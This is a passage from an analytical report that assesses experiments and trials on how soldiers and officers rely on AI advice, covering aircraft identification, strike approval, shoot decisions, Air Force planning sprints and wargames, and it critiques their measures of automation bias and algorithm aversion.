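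The same way of counting makes the two groups look so alike. If nobody in either group had ever changed an answer, both would have had an "aversion" rate of about 50%. The similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore not evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms.

Cadets were influenced more by whether the adviser was described as tested than by whether it was described as an AI or a human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing, compared with 6.5% for an AI and 6.1% for a human. The public barely reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one. The cadets were responding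 to an official assurance, which helps only if it is accurate.

The experiment tested only for commission errors. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment could not test whether cadets used to alerts would overlook an aircraft that triggered none.

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, comes closer to the decision whether to bomb a building than tests of recognising aircraft in pictures do. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan for the research, in which military personnel would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether personnel would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or less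 because of doubts about its limits and about who answers for mistakes.

Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a reconstruction of a real targeting system's interface and functions, according to the abstract reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, according to Shereshevsky. The gap was widest when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, but disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

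The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay give the direction of these effects but not their size. A commander would treat distrust of the software very differently if it changed one decision in five rather than one in fifty.

The gap is also hard to interpret, because there is no known correct answer to whether to launch a strike that might kill ten civilians. If the human officers' intelligence really is more reliable than the software's, people are right to hesitate over the software, and their reluctance is not algorithm aversion. The experiment shows that people treat the two sources differently, but it does not establish which source deserves more trust.

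For the same reason, the result does not rule out that officers rely too much on software. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 strikes when human analysts recommend them and 80 of the same 100 when software does. The study's comparison would count this as aversion to software. But if only 60 of the 100 strikes were based on sound intelligence, the officers would still have approved at least 20 unsound strikes that software recommended. To detect this kind of automation bias, researchers would have to plant recommendations with flaws that a careful officer could spot and count how many were approved.

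The finding is evidence against the common claim that people defer to a recommendation because it comes from a computer. In this experiment, the computer's involvement made people more reluctant. The finding also suggests that their reluctance grows when more civilians are at risk, which is when critics of military AI most fear that people will approve recommendations without scrutiny. Reports from Gaza of human checks lasting under a minute suggest that people do defer, although RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists pressure to produce targets and fatigue among the likely causes, along with automation bias.

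### Explanations as a remedy

The Israeli researchers call the extra information "explainable AI", a general term for features that show why software reached its result. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, describes strike scenarios in the second experiment that came with three points of source data. If that description is right, the feature showed people what had gone into the recommendation.

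A hypothetical case shows why this might help. An officer who sees only "weapons store, strike recommended" can either trust or distrust the system. If the screen also lists an intercepted call, a drone image and an informant's report, the officer can ask whether the image is recent and whether the call and the report are independent of each other. The decision then depends less on the software's reputation, which may explain why the gap between human and machine sources disappeared.

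Closing that gap may not improve decisions. The extra detail could lead officers to accept more of the good recommendations and reject more of the bad ones, or it could just look thorough and lead them to accept more of both. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which suggests the first outcome, but only a test with both good and bad recommendations could establish it.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best protection against automation bias comes from designs that make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A force that adds explanations to overcome its officers' reluctance to follow machine advice could therefore make them more likely to approve flawed recommendations.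 Asking officers to find the weakest piece of evidence before they approve a strike would be slower, but it would at least make them use the information on the screen.

### Shoot or hold fire in Australia

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment on the simplest form of machine advice, a label on a screen. The labels came from "vision AI", software that detects, tracks and labels objects in video. The participants, trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, each played a gunner who protected colleagues on foot by operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

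Every cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. In half the clips, a person in military or civilian clothing, carrying a rifle or a camera, came out of a cabin towards a colleague. In the other half, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. The researchers added labels that imitated those of a commercial product, Athena AI. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none.

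In the first round, with 54 cadets, labels made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the cadets hadn't needed the labels because the footage was so clear, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 other cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
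|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to the clips with the rifle and the camera, but the percentages average out to the accuracy over all the clips, so they very probably cover both sets.

In the blurred footage, cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones. This is almost certainly due to chance, and it shows how noisy the data are. Each percentage in the table is based on about 216 decisions for the clear footage and 108 for the blurred. If the decisions were independent, which is a simplification because each cadet made 12, the true benefit of a correct label over an incorrect one could be anywhere from −5 to +11 percentage points in the clear round and from −15 to +9 in the blurred round. The difference would have had to be about 11 points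 in the clear round and 17 in the blurred one for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

In the West Point experiment, wrong AI advice turned about 8% of cadets' answers from right to wrong. If incorrect labels had had an equally large harmful effect in the Australian experiment, compared with no label, the first round would have had about an even chance of detecting it and the second about a one in four chance. The two results therefore do not contradict each other. The Australian data make a very large effect unlikely, but they do not rule out one that would matter a great deal to the people soldiers might shoot.

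In the blurred clips with the rifle or camera, cadets tended to do worse without a label than with one. Of the eight label effects, this one came closest to statistical significance but fell short, and one result of that size among eight could easily be luck. The effect is worth testing again, because a box around an object might help a gunner by drawing attention to it, whatever the label says.

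### The camera that looked like a weapon

The object a person carried affected cadets' decisions far more than the labels did. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing under an incorrect label. In clear footage, it was 94% if the person carried a rifle and 32% if the person carried a camera. In blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. Most cadets in that situation therefore shot someone who was holding a camera. The researchers attribute the errors to the camera's unusual shape, and say they chose it because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in real operations.

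They nevertheless describe the cadets as hesitant to fire. They report that, in clear footage, the cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when the right choice was to hold fire and 68.9% of the time when it was to shoot. This is inconsistent with the camera result. The percentages make sense if they are grouped by the cadets' choices instead, so that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct but only 68.9% of decisions to shoot were. On that reading, the cadets' main fault was shooting too readily.

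A correct "camera" label would have helped most in these clips, but the published model estimates one average effect of labelling across the rifle and camera clips, so it does not show whether the label prevented mistakes in them. The gun and phone clips could not show much either, because cadets got about 94% of them right in clear footage, which left little for a label to improve.

Participants also had a good reason to ignore the labels. As Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Half of the labels that appeared were wrong, and many cadets said that they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. It would be algorithm aversion to abandon a system that is right 95% of the time over one error, but it is good judgement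 to abandon one that is right only half the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments set the software's reliability at 80%, with random errors.

Dobos and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people are more comfortable relying on their eyes, as they have all their lives, than trusting unfamiliar software. They warn against concluding that vision AI will never influence decisions in battle. They argue more narrowly that both sides of the ethical debate assume soldiers will pay attention to the software and that this assumption needs testing, which is a reasonable conclusion to draw from a study of 81 cadets.

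### What soldiers say about trusting AI

Surveys are cheaper than experiments, and armed forces may be tempted to use them to find out whether their people trust AI too much. Paul Lushenko has surveyed American military attitudes twice. In 2024, he and Robert Sparrow asked cadets about AI and future war. In 2025, he used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, to show which features matter. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it.

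The West Point cadets expressed similarly mixed views of AI. Kahn and colleagues measured net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed. Net agreement that AI has many beneficial applications was 88% among cadets and 73% among young members of the public. But cadets were more inclined to call AI dangerous (36% against 16%). On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people (−7%), whereas the public agreed (+27%).

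Survey answers did not predict behaviour very well. On a 0-to-1 index of overall trust in AI, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. Within each group, people who expressed more trust were not significantly more likely to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn did find an effect of overall trust in their sample of 9,000, so the 870 trials used in the later model may have been too few to detect a real but modest link. Even so, a questionnaire would be a poor way to decide which officer should supervise a targeting system.

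Soldiers may also not know how a machine has influenced them. After each blurred clip, the Australian cadets rated how the labels had affected their decision. They reported a negative effect for 45% of the incorrect labels and a positive effect for 38% of the correct ones, although their accuracy hardly varied with the label. A label can therefore unsettle or reassure people without changing what they do. The cadets also remained highly confident when they were wrong, and were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage, so a commander would learn little by asking a gunner how sure they are.

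### Why the results differ

The experiments set people different problems, and much of the apparent disagreement follows from that.

| Experiment | Could participants check the evidence? | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point | Yes, in the easier rounds | Right or wrong advice, from an AI or a human | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong AI advice |
| Israel | Much better once they saw more detail | Human or AI source, amount of detail | Less willingness to approve strikes on AI information; more detail removed the gap |
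| Australia | Yes, less easily when blurred | Correct, incorrect or no label | No detectable effect of labels |

The amount of evidence people can see for themselves probably matters most. A cadet who can see an aircraft's tail or a gunner who can see a rifle can compare the AI's advice with what they see. An officer who receives only a recommendation to strike a distant building must decide how far to trust its source. This would explain why it made little difference at West Point whether the adviser was human or artificial, but mattered in Israel until participants saw more detail.

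It also suggests that the West Point analysis left out the most revealing trials. In the five harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore excluded these rounds from their count of errors, which was the right way to measure errors that a person could have avoided. But soldiers mostly need decision-support systems for things they cannot verify in time, and the published error rates do not cover those cases.

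Stakes may explain part of the difference. Earlier research found that people become more cautious about algorithms as decisions become more serious, and the Israeli results fit that pattern. The aircraft task did not require participants to imagine killing civilians. The Australian cadets did decide whether to shoot, but they did so by clicking a mouse, and the clips reused the same actors. Some complained that 20 seconds was too long to create urgency.

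The participants' backgrounds could also matter. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that news from Ukraine and Gaza, and stories about unreliable chatbots, had already shaped their cadets' views of AI. Israeli personnel would have had stronger reasons to hold views about targeting software. According to the comment on Schneier's post, the Israeli paper's tables also link approval of strikes to a desire for vengeance, being male and having conservative politics. If so, the same software could produce different decisions in different units, and an average over 2,015 people would hide those differences.

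No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Doing so would require one group of soldiers to judge the same targets while researchers varied whether the evidence was visible and whether few or many civilians were at risk.

### What calm, brief experiments leave out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian cadets watched about four minutes of video. Neither is long enough for attention to wane in the way that Zerilli and colleagues describe. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Advice that is wrong half the time is among the least likely to make people complacent. The low error rates at West Point and in Australia therefore suggest that cadets respond well to an unfamiliar, unreliable system, but they are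 weak evidence of how cadets would treat a system that had worked well for a year.

The people tested were also at the start of their careers. Only four of the 81 Australian participants reported any combat experience. Of the 529 West Point cadets whom the course director emailed, 236 completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. These volunteers may be more interested in AI than the cadets who did not take part. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and with officers later in their careers, who might do better or worse than cadets.

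Stress can push people away from the machine as well as towards it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting, according to Kahn and colleagues, a correct identification from the ship's combat system. As an example of reliance on the machine, Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the identification and tracking systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings.

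The Patriot crews worked in an organisation that had already decided how far to trust the machine, and no test of individuals can capture the effect of that decision. If a procedure tells officers to accept the software's output unless they can prove it wrong, even an officer whose trust in the software is perfectly calibrated will pass on its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues would not call this automation bias, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure. They suggest studying it with teams in a laboratory.

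## Trials and wargames in which staffs plan with AI

Members of a military staff divide up a problem, build on each other's work and give a commander a plan, which has little in common with a cadet identifying aircraft alone. The US Air Force has been testing AI on this kind of staff work since April 2025, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Most of the participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a radar plane or a ground station.

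Each sprint lasts about two weeks and uses a simulated battle at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Developers from several companies and a military coding team build software for one or more parts of the crews' job. The crews try the software and suggest changes, and the Air Force compares their work with and without it.

### Faster crews in the first sprint

DASH 1 dealt with a decision that comes early in a battle. When something new appears, such as an enemy missile launcher or a downed pilot, the crew must work out how it could respond and which of those responses the rules allow. American and Canadian crews worked through a scenario with only their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software.

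According to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), which reprints the Air Force's account, the crews' average decision time fell seven-fold once they had the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had without it and produced three times as many valid options, with about the same error rate.

The seven-fold gain is the only figure from the 2025 sprints that clearly measures people and software working together. It probably overstates what the software contributed, because the crews had already practised on a similar scenario and had spent days discussing these decisions with developers. A final run without the software would have shown how much faster practice alone had made them. The error rate covers only the software's own answers, so nobody outside the trial can tell whether the crews corrected its mistakes or passed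 them on.

### More options than a crew can read

In DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

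A person who spent ten seconds on each option would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000 of them, and 50 minutes to read the 300 or so for a single problem. In ten seconds, a person can read a line that pairs an aircraft with a weapon but can hardly work out whether the attack would succeed.

In practice the software would have to rank the options and show the crew only a few. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, described such an arrangement in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. To Ohlund, a person "in the loop" helps to create the options, while a person "on the loop" makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and prioritised them. His definition gives the person on the loop a more active role than Army Cyber Command's does. A human always makes the final decision under Ohlund's definition, but software may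 already have discarded 295 of the 300 options. The British ministry's warning about filtering therefore applies, because an officer cannot choose an option that the software does not show.

The Department of War says the software is about as accurate as people and that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude said that software had generated ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to write three, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. A plan might, for example, assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show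 Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to account for such factors.

Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures that the software was about 400 times faster. Much of that advantage disappears if somebody has to check the plans. If checking one plan against the weather, the fuel and the route takes three minutes, checking all ten would take half an hour, almost twice as long as the people needed to write their three. A crew that needs only one sound plan could stop when it found one. If 70% of the plans are sound, that would take a little over four minutes on average, compared with more than five minutes to write one plan by hand. The handwritten plan would need checking too, so the software would still save time, but only minutes.

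The three-minute figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Software that showed the cloud cover next to the weapon's sensor type would make this particular mistake obvious in seconds. Counting options rewards developers for producing more options, even if nobody can use them. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns planners against relying too much on quantitative metrics and recalls the "body count" that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam.

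### How one tool scored 97%

Participants in DASH 3, in September 2025, had to produce complete courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. Six companies and a military team supplied the software, and the crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were standard, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled navy ship adrift at sea.

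Nellis Air Force Base reported that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and took them outside their normal training. The crews had an hour for problems that ranged well beyond air operations. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real performance data are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified approximations, which were unfamiliar to people used to the real figures.

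People and software were given the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets listing missiles and jammers and their chances of success. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered the figures, while the software did not. However, the company behind the best tool had first converted all the spreadsheets and written passages into a form its program could use.

Some of these caveats weaken the result more than others. Real staffs are also tired, hurried and faced with unfamiliar problems, so a tool that remembers every figure would be useful in war. The use of unclassified data is a more serious weakness, because it deprived crews of knowledge they would normally have. The data preparation also matters, because part of the 97% is due to people having time to tidy the information beforehand. A staff whose information changes by the hour may not have that time.

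The comparison also favours the machine, because it sets the best of several tools against a typical crew. Even if all the tools were equally good, one would score highest by chance. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best crew. In the first two sprints, software and people made errors at about the same rate, so the large gap in the third may come from weaker human performance as well as better software.

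The score is also weak evidence of whether a tool has the fault that Claude described. The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, and the organisers introduced it by hand, for example by telling crews that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score well without having learned which weapons can see through cloud.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. This suggests that crews edited the plans, but the Air Force has not published the share of edited plans that were valid. It could be higher or lower than the software's 97%. The crews may have caught the few bad plans, since checking a plan is often easier than writing one. But more than half of the plans they wrote themselves from the same briefing failed, so they may also have spoiled some sound ones. If they corrected all three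 flawed plans in 100 but spoiled four sound ones, the valid share would fall to 96%.

None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund. Drafting courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

### Linking the tools in 2026

The Air Force began to join the planning steps together in May 2026 at the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One company's software listed the possible actions, a second company's matched weapons to them, and a third company's drafted the courses of action.

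*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that his team had needed up to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the software. Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, also reports that the volume and quality of plans rose markedly in the second week. In both cases the crews had an extra week's practice as well as better software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions.

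Linking tools makes small error rates matter more. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time, and a mistake at any step ruins the plan, about 91% of plans will be sound. Over 13 steps the figure drops to 67%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them on the way. A crew that checks each step's output can do much better, but it has to stop the software 13 times, which uses up some of the time the software saves.

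*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes a second event, in July, in which crews again used software that recommended actions and drafted courses of action. This time the Air Force measured the crews' workload and compared, in real time, runs with and without the companies' software, so it should have the data for a joint score. Henley gives no results, only a statement by Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources.

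The published results tell outsiders much more about the software than about crews using it:

| Event | Task | Software compared with people | Crews using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about a new object | Three times as many valid options, similar error rate | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 30 times as many options, similar accuracy | No figures |
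| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people | No figures |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | No figures | One officer's estimate of five or six times the output |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and draft courses of action | No figures | No figures |

No event has produced a published figure for the quality of the decisions crews made with the software. Ohlund wants future trials to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to what commanders face but harder to score, because judges could no longer sort the plans into valid and invalid.

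### "The machine said it was okay"

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific that staff officers on a US Army War College course played in July 2025. One team could use Donovan, the planning platform whose trouble with movement rates Pfaff reported. It was running GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI had released in May 2024. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had learned in an earlier exercise, but the players turned to it as soon as they could and started from its flawed plan.

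Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The team built on it and did not see the problem until 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

The episode combines two kinds of error. The team as a whole was anchored, meaning that the first plan it saw limited what it considered next. A confident colonel with a bad first idea could have had the same effect. One player also showed clear automation bias by citing the machine after the team had found the flaw, but the others evidently disagreed.

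Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report how long teams without software took to notice flaws in their own first plans. A better test would be to give several teams the same flawed plan, tell half of them that an officer had written it, and time how long each took to find the flaw. If both groups took equally long, the remedy would be to make staffs prepare more than one plan, whether a person or software drafts the first.

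The game does support Wilcox and Metcalf's advice that planners should think a problem through before they consult the software. In the model of two judges, doing so keeps the person's errors independent of the machine's. It also gives the team its own plan to compare with the machine's, which might have exposed the missing resources sooner.

### Taiwan and the limits of pattern-matching

Wilcox and Metcalf go further and argue that language models cannot make the kind of inference that command requires. They distinguish inductive reasoning, which predicts from past observations, from abductive reasoning. In philosophy, abduction usually means reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. If an enemy's radios go quiet, for example, an intelligence officer may infer that an attack is coming. Wilcox and Metcalf use the term more broadly, to mean making decisions in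 unprecedented situations.

They argue that command decisions follow no stable pattern, citing the historian Lawrence Freedman's study of decisions made since the Korean War. They also argue that a language model, because it learns patterns from existing text, will by design hold back new ideas when something unforeseen happens. They conclude that a model cannot supply the judgement that command needs, however skilfully a person prompts it.

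Their evidence comes from another exercise that July, in which Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the first recommendation from Donovan, the AI system. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and the students did not consider it, nor did Donovan's output include it. The lead facilitator pointed out the omission and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular news topic.

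This is weak support for the argument. The students missed Taiwan too, and that does not show that people are incapable of abduction. The facilitator noticed the gap by comparing these students with earlier groups, which is reasoning from past observation. Writers on conflict between the United States and China discuss Taiwan constantly, so the model failed to bring up something relevant that its training data almost certainly contained. Asking "What have we overlooked?" might have been enough to fix that. Wilcox and Metcalf believe that no prompt would have helped, but they do not report trying this one.

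Models released since GPT-4o also provide evidence against the argument from design. They too learn from existing text, yet they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which required arguments that nobody had written down before. This refutes the second step, that learning from existing text prevents new ideas, as a general claim about language models. It does not show that they can guess what an enemy commander will do. A staff cannot check such a guess until the enemy moves, whereas a mathematician can check a proof line by line.

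DASH 3 gives more direct military evidence, although the Air Force has not said which of the tools used language models. Its best tool planned better than people on problems chosen to be unfamiliar, and Ohlund says the software took account of fuel and timing, the kind of limits Donovan had missed. But the DASH 3 briefing pack contained the facts a planner needed, whereas the Taiwan exercise tested whether a model would identify something important that was missing from the scenario. There seems to be no public record of anyone repeating the Taiwan exercise with a current model, although this would be easy. The organisers could give the same scenario to the model and to new groups of students, ask both for missing considerations, and have judges score the lists without knowing who wrote them.

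Wilcox and Metcalf accept that the technology has already advanced, and they cite the weaknesses they saw in calculation, geography and memory as reasons not to reorganise staffs around AI in the near term. That conclusion is easier to defend than the claim about abduction, but it needs fresh evidence each time the models change.

### Who owns the plan?

Wilcox and Metcalf's other argument would hold even if models became excellent planners. American doctrine distinguishes the art of command, which includes judgement and the ability to inspire people, from the supporting science of control, which includes staff procedures and information systems. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can help with the science of control, but fear that a force which keeps improving it will let the art of command decline.

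Their main concern is mission command. A subordinate who loses contact with headquarters is supposed to act on the commander's intent, which is possible only if the commander had a clear intent and both of them understood it. A plan that software produced through a chain of steps may contain choices that no person ever considered. If a bridge in the plan is down, an officer who helped to choose it knows whether the crossing mattered for speed or for surprise and can look for a substitute, but an officer who only approved the plan may not know why the bridge was chosen.

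The remedy, which Wilcox and Metcalf call ownership, is that the person who briefs a plan must understand it and answer for its consequences. They say anyone who begins to lose that understanding should work without the machine until they regain it. They also want instructors who train planners to push models until they fail, so that the planners see the limits for themselves.

Commanders of large modern forces, however, already leave most of the planning to their staffs. They approve work whose reasoning they see only in part, and mission command has worked despite this. But a commander can question a staff officer, who remembers why the staff chose one bridge over another. A language model can also give reasons, but they may not match how it arrived at the plan. Trials could measure whether AI damages officers' ownership of a plan by taking the software away, changing one fact and asking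 the officers to adapt the plan. The War College games did not include such a test, so the mission-command argument still rests on reasoning about how staffs work.

### Soldiers analysing a gas attack

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment that compared the scores of people who used AI with those of people who did not. The researchers randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies to the two groups. One soldier was excluded because of a technical fault, which left 14 with AI and 15 without. One of the paper's four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

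Each participant received 50 news articles, only about a third of them directly useful, and had to use them to brief a military leader on the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force, while Syria, Russia and Iran claimed that a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of poison gas. The participants spent 25 minutes answering questions with sources and five minutes rating how likely various statements were.

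The AI group could ask questions in ordinary language and read automatic summaries. Its software also highlighted names, places and dates. The control group could search by keyword and see the opening words of each paragraph. Seven experienced analysts had earlier done the same work without AI or a time limit, and both groups were scored against their answers.

Soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without it. Because there were so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The AI group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts', but the difference was small and only just statistically significant.

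The software helped most with questions that had short, factual answers, such as how many people had been injured. The researchers found no significant benefit on questions that called for an argument. This result fits Pfaff's distinction between puzzles and mysteries but does not prove it, because the groups were too small to rule out a moderate gain on the harder questions. Those questions also tended to come later, when many participants were running out of time.

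The AI search gave wrong answers to two trick questions because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. One question asked which other countries had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The correct answer to both was "none". Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers repeated the wrong answers. That number would have shown how often people caught the software's mistakes, though on only two questions.

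The design probably favoured the AI in one respect. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", even those unrelated to the attack, so the most obvious keyword search could not pick out the relevant ones. Analysts without AI do face this problem, but a control group with a better conventional search engine might have narrowed the gap with the AI group.

In Nitzl and colleagues' experiment, soldiers using AI found more correct answers in 30 minutes than a control group did in the same time. The experiment did not test the software alone, so it cannot show whether the soldiers improved on the software's answers or mostly copied them. Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took an average of 3 hours 49 minutes and the AI group only 30 minutes. That comparison does not show that AI saved time, since the control group also had 30 minutes and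 the experts were working to a higher standard.

### Planning without consequences

Trials like these are good at measuring how quickly a staff produces plans and at exposing faults, such as the infrared weapon under cloud, so that developers can repair them before anybody depends on the software. The quality of the plans is harder to establish because nobody carries them out. In DASH, a plan was "valid" if it met the judges' standard, but the Air Force has not published its scoring rules or said whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

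The participants' role also affects how carefully they check. At MASH the Air Force told crews to act as expert evaluators and look for limits in the software's logic, while the developers sat directly behind them. People whose job is to find mistakes will probably find more than a crew that has used the program every night for six months and has a queue of targets waiting.

Real responsibility could make officers either more or less willing to follow the software. An officer who may have to live with the deaths of civilians or friendly troops has a strong reason to examine a plan closely, and might reject good advice out of caution. The Israeli experiments suggest this, although their strikes were also hypothetical. But an officer who expects an inquiry also has a reason to follow the software, because overruling a correct recommendation may be harder to defend than accepting a wrong one.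 The claim that "the machine said it was okay", which only annoys the other players in a wargame, could become part of an officer's defence after a real strike. Whether officers would rely on it depends partly on whether their superiors accept it as an excuse.

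## Field trials of soldiers and pilots working with robots

Unlike planning software, which has no effect until somebody acts on its output, a battlefield robot moves away from its operator and can get stuck, run out of power, lose its radio link or be hit. The operator has to work out what is happening around the robot from a video feed or an icon on a map, and the soldiers behind it have to time their movements to match the robot's. Field trials can show whether people can do this, but few have measured it.

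### Sending robots ahead of the infantry

The US Army uses the name "human-machine integrated formations" for units in which robots make first contact. The aim is to "never again trade blood for first contact", as reported in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023). In September 2023 the Army chose an experimental company at Fort Moore, Georgia, to set up the first such platoon. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes how it worked.

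The platoon had 18 infantry soldiers. A headquarters of four directed an air section of five and a ground section of nine. The air section flew a reconnaissance drone, a drone that dropped munitions about as powerful as mortar rounds, and a loitering munition, which circles until its operator picks a target and then dives into it. The ground section had three unmanned vehicles called ORIGINs, each usually armed with a machine gun, and two four-legged robots for looking behind walls and up staircases. One soldier operated each ORIGIN and another fired its gun. The section leader controlled the guns' rate of fire, as the leader of a machine-gun squad would, and the platoon leader decided where all the machines went.

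In an attack, the drones flew in front, the ground robots followed, and the soldiers came last. The operators stayed behind the leading troops for protection.

This arrangement kept soldiers farther from the enemy but did not save labour. The operators of the legged robots could also fly small drones, but not at the same time, so the two sections could run about eight machines at once with 14 people, or nearly two people per machine.

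Soldiers learned to use all the equipment in a week and mastered it, including fault-finding, in about two. They then trained against an opposing force that was free to fight as it liked. In March 2024 the platoon joined Project Convergence, the Army's series of large experiments, at the National Training Center in California. There it supported a cavalry squadron and a parachute infantry battalion against the centre's resident opposing force.

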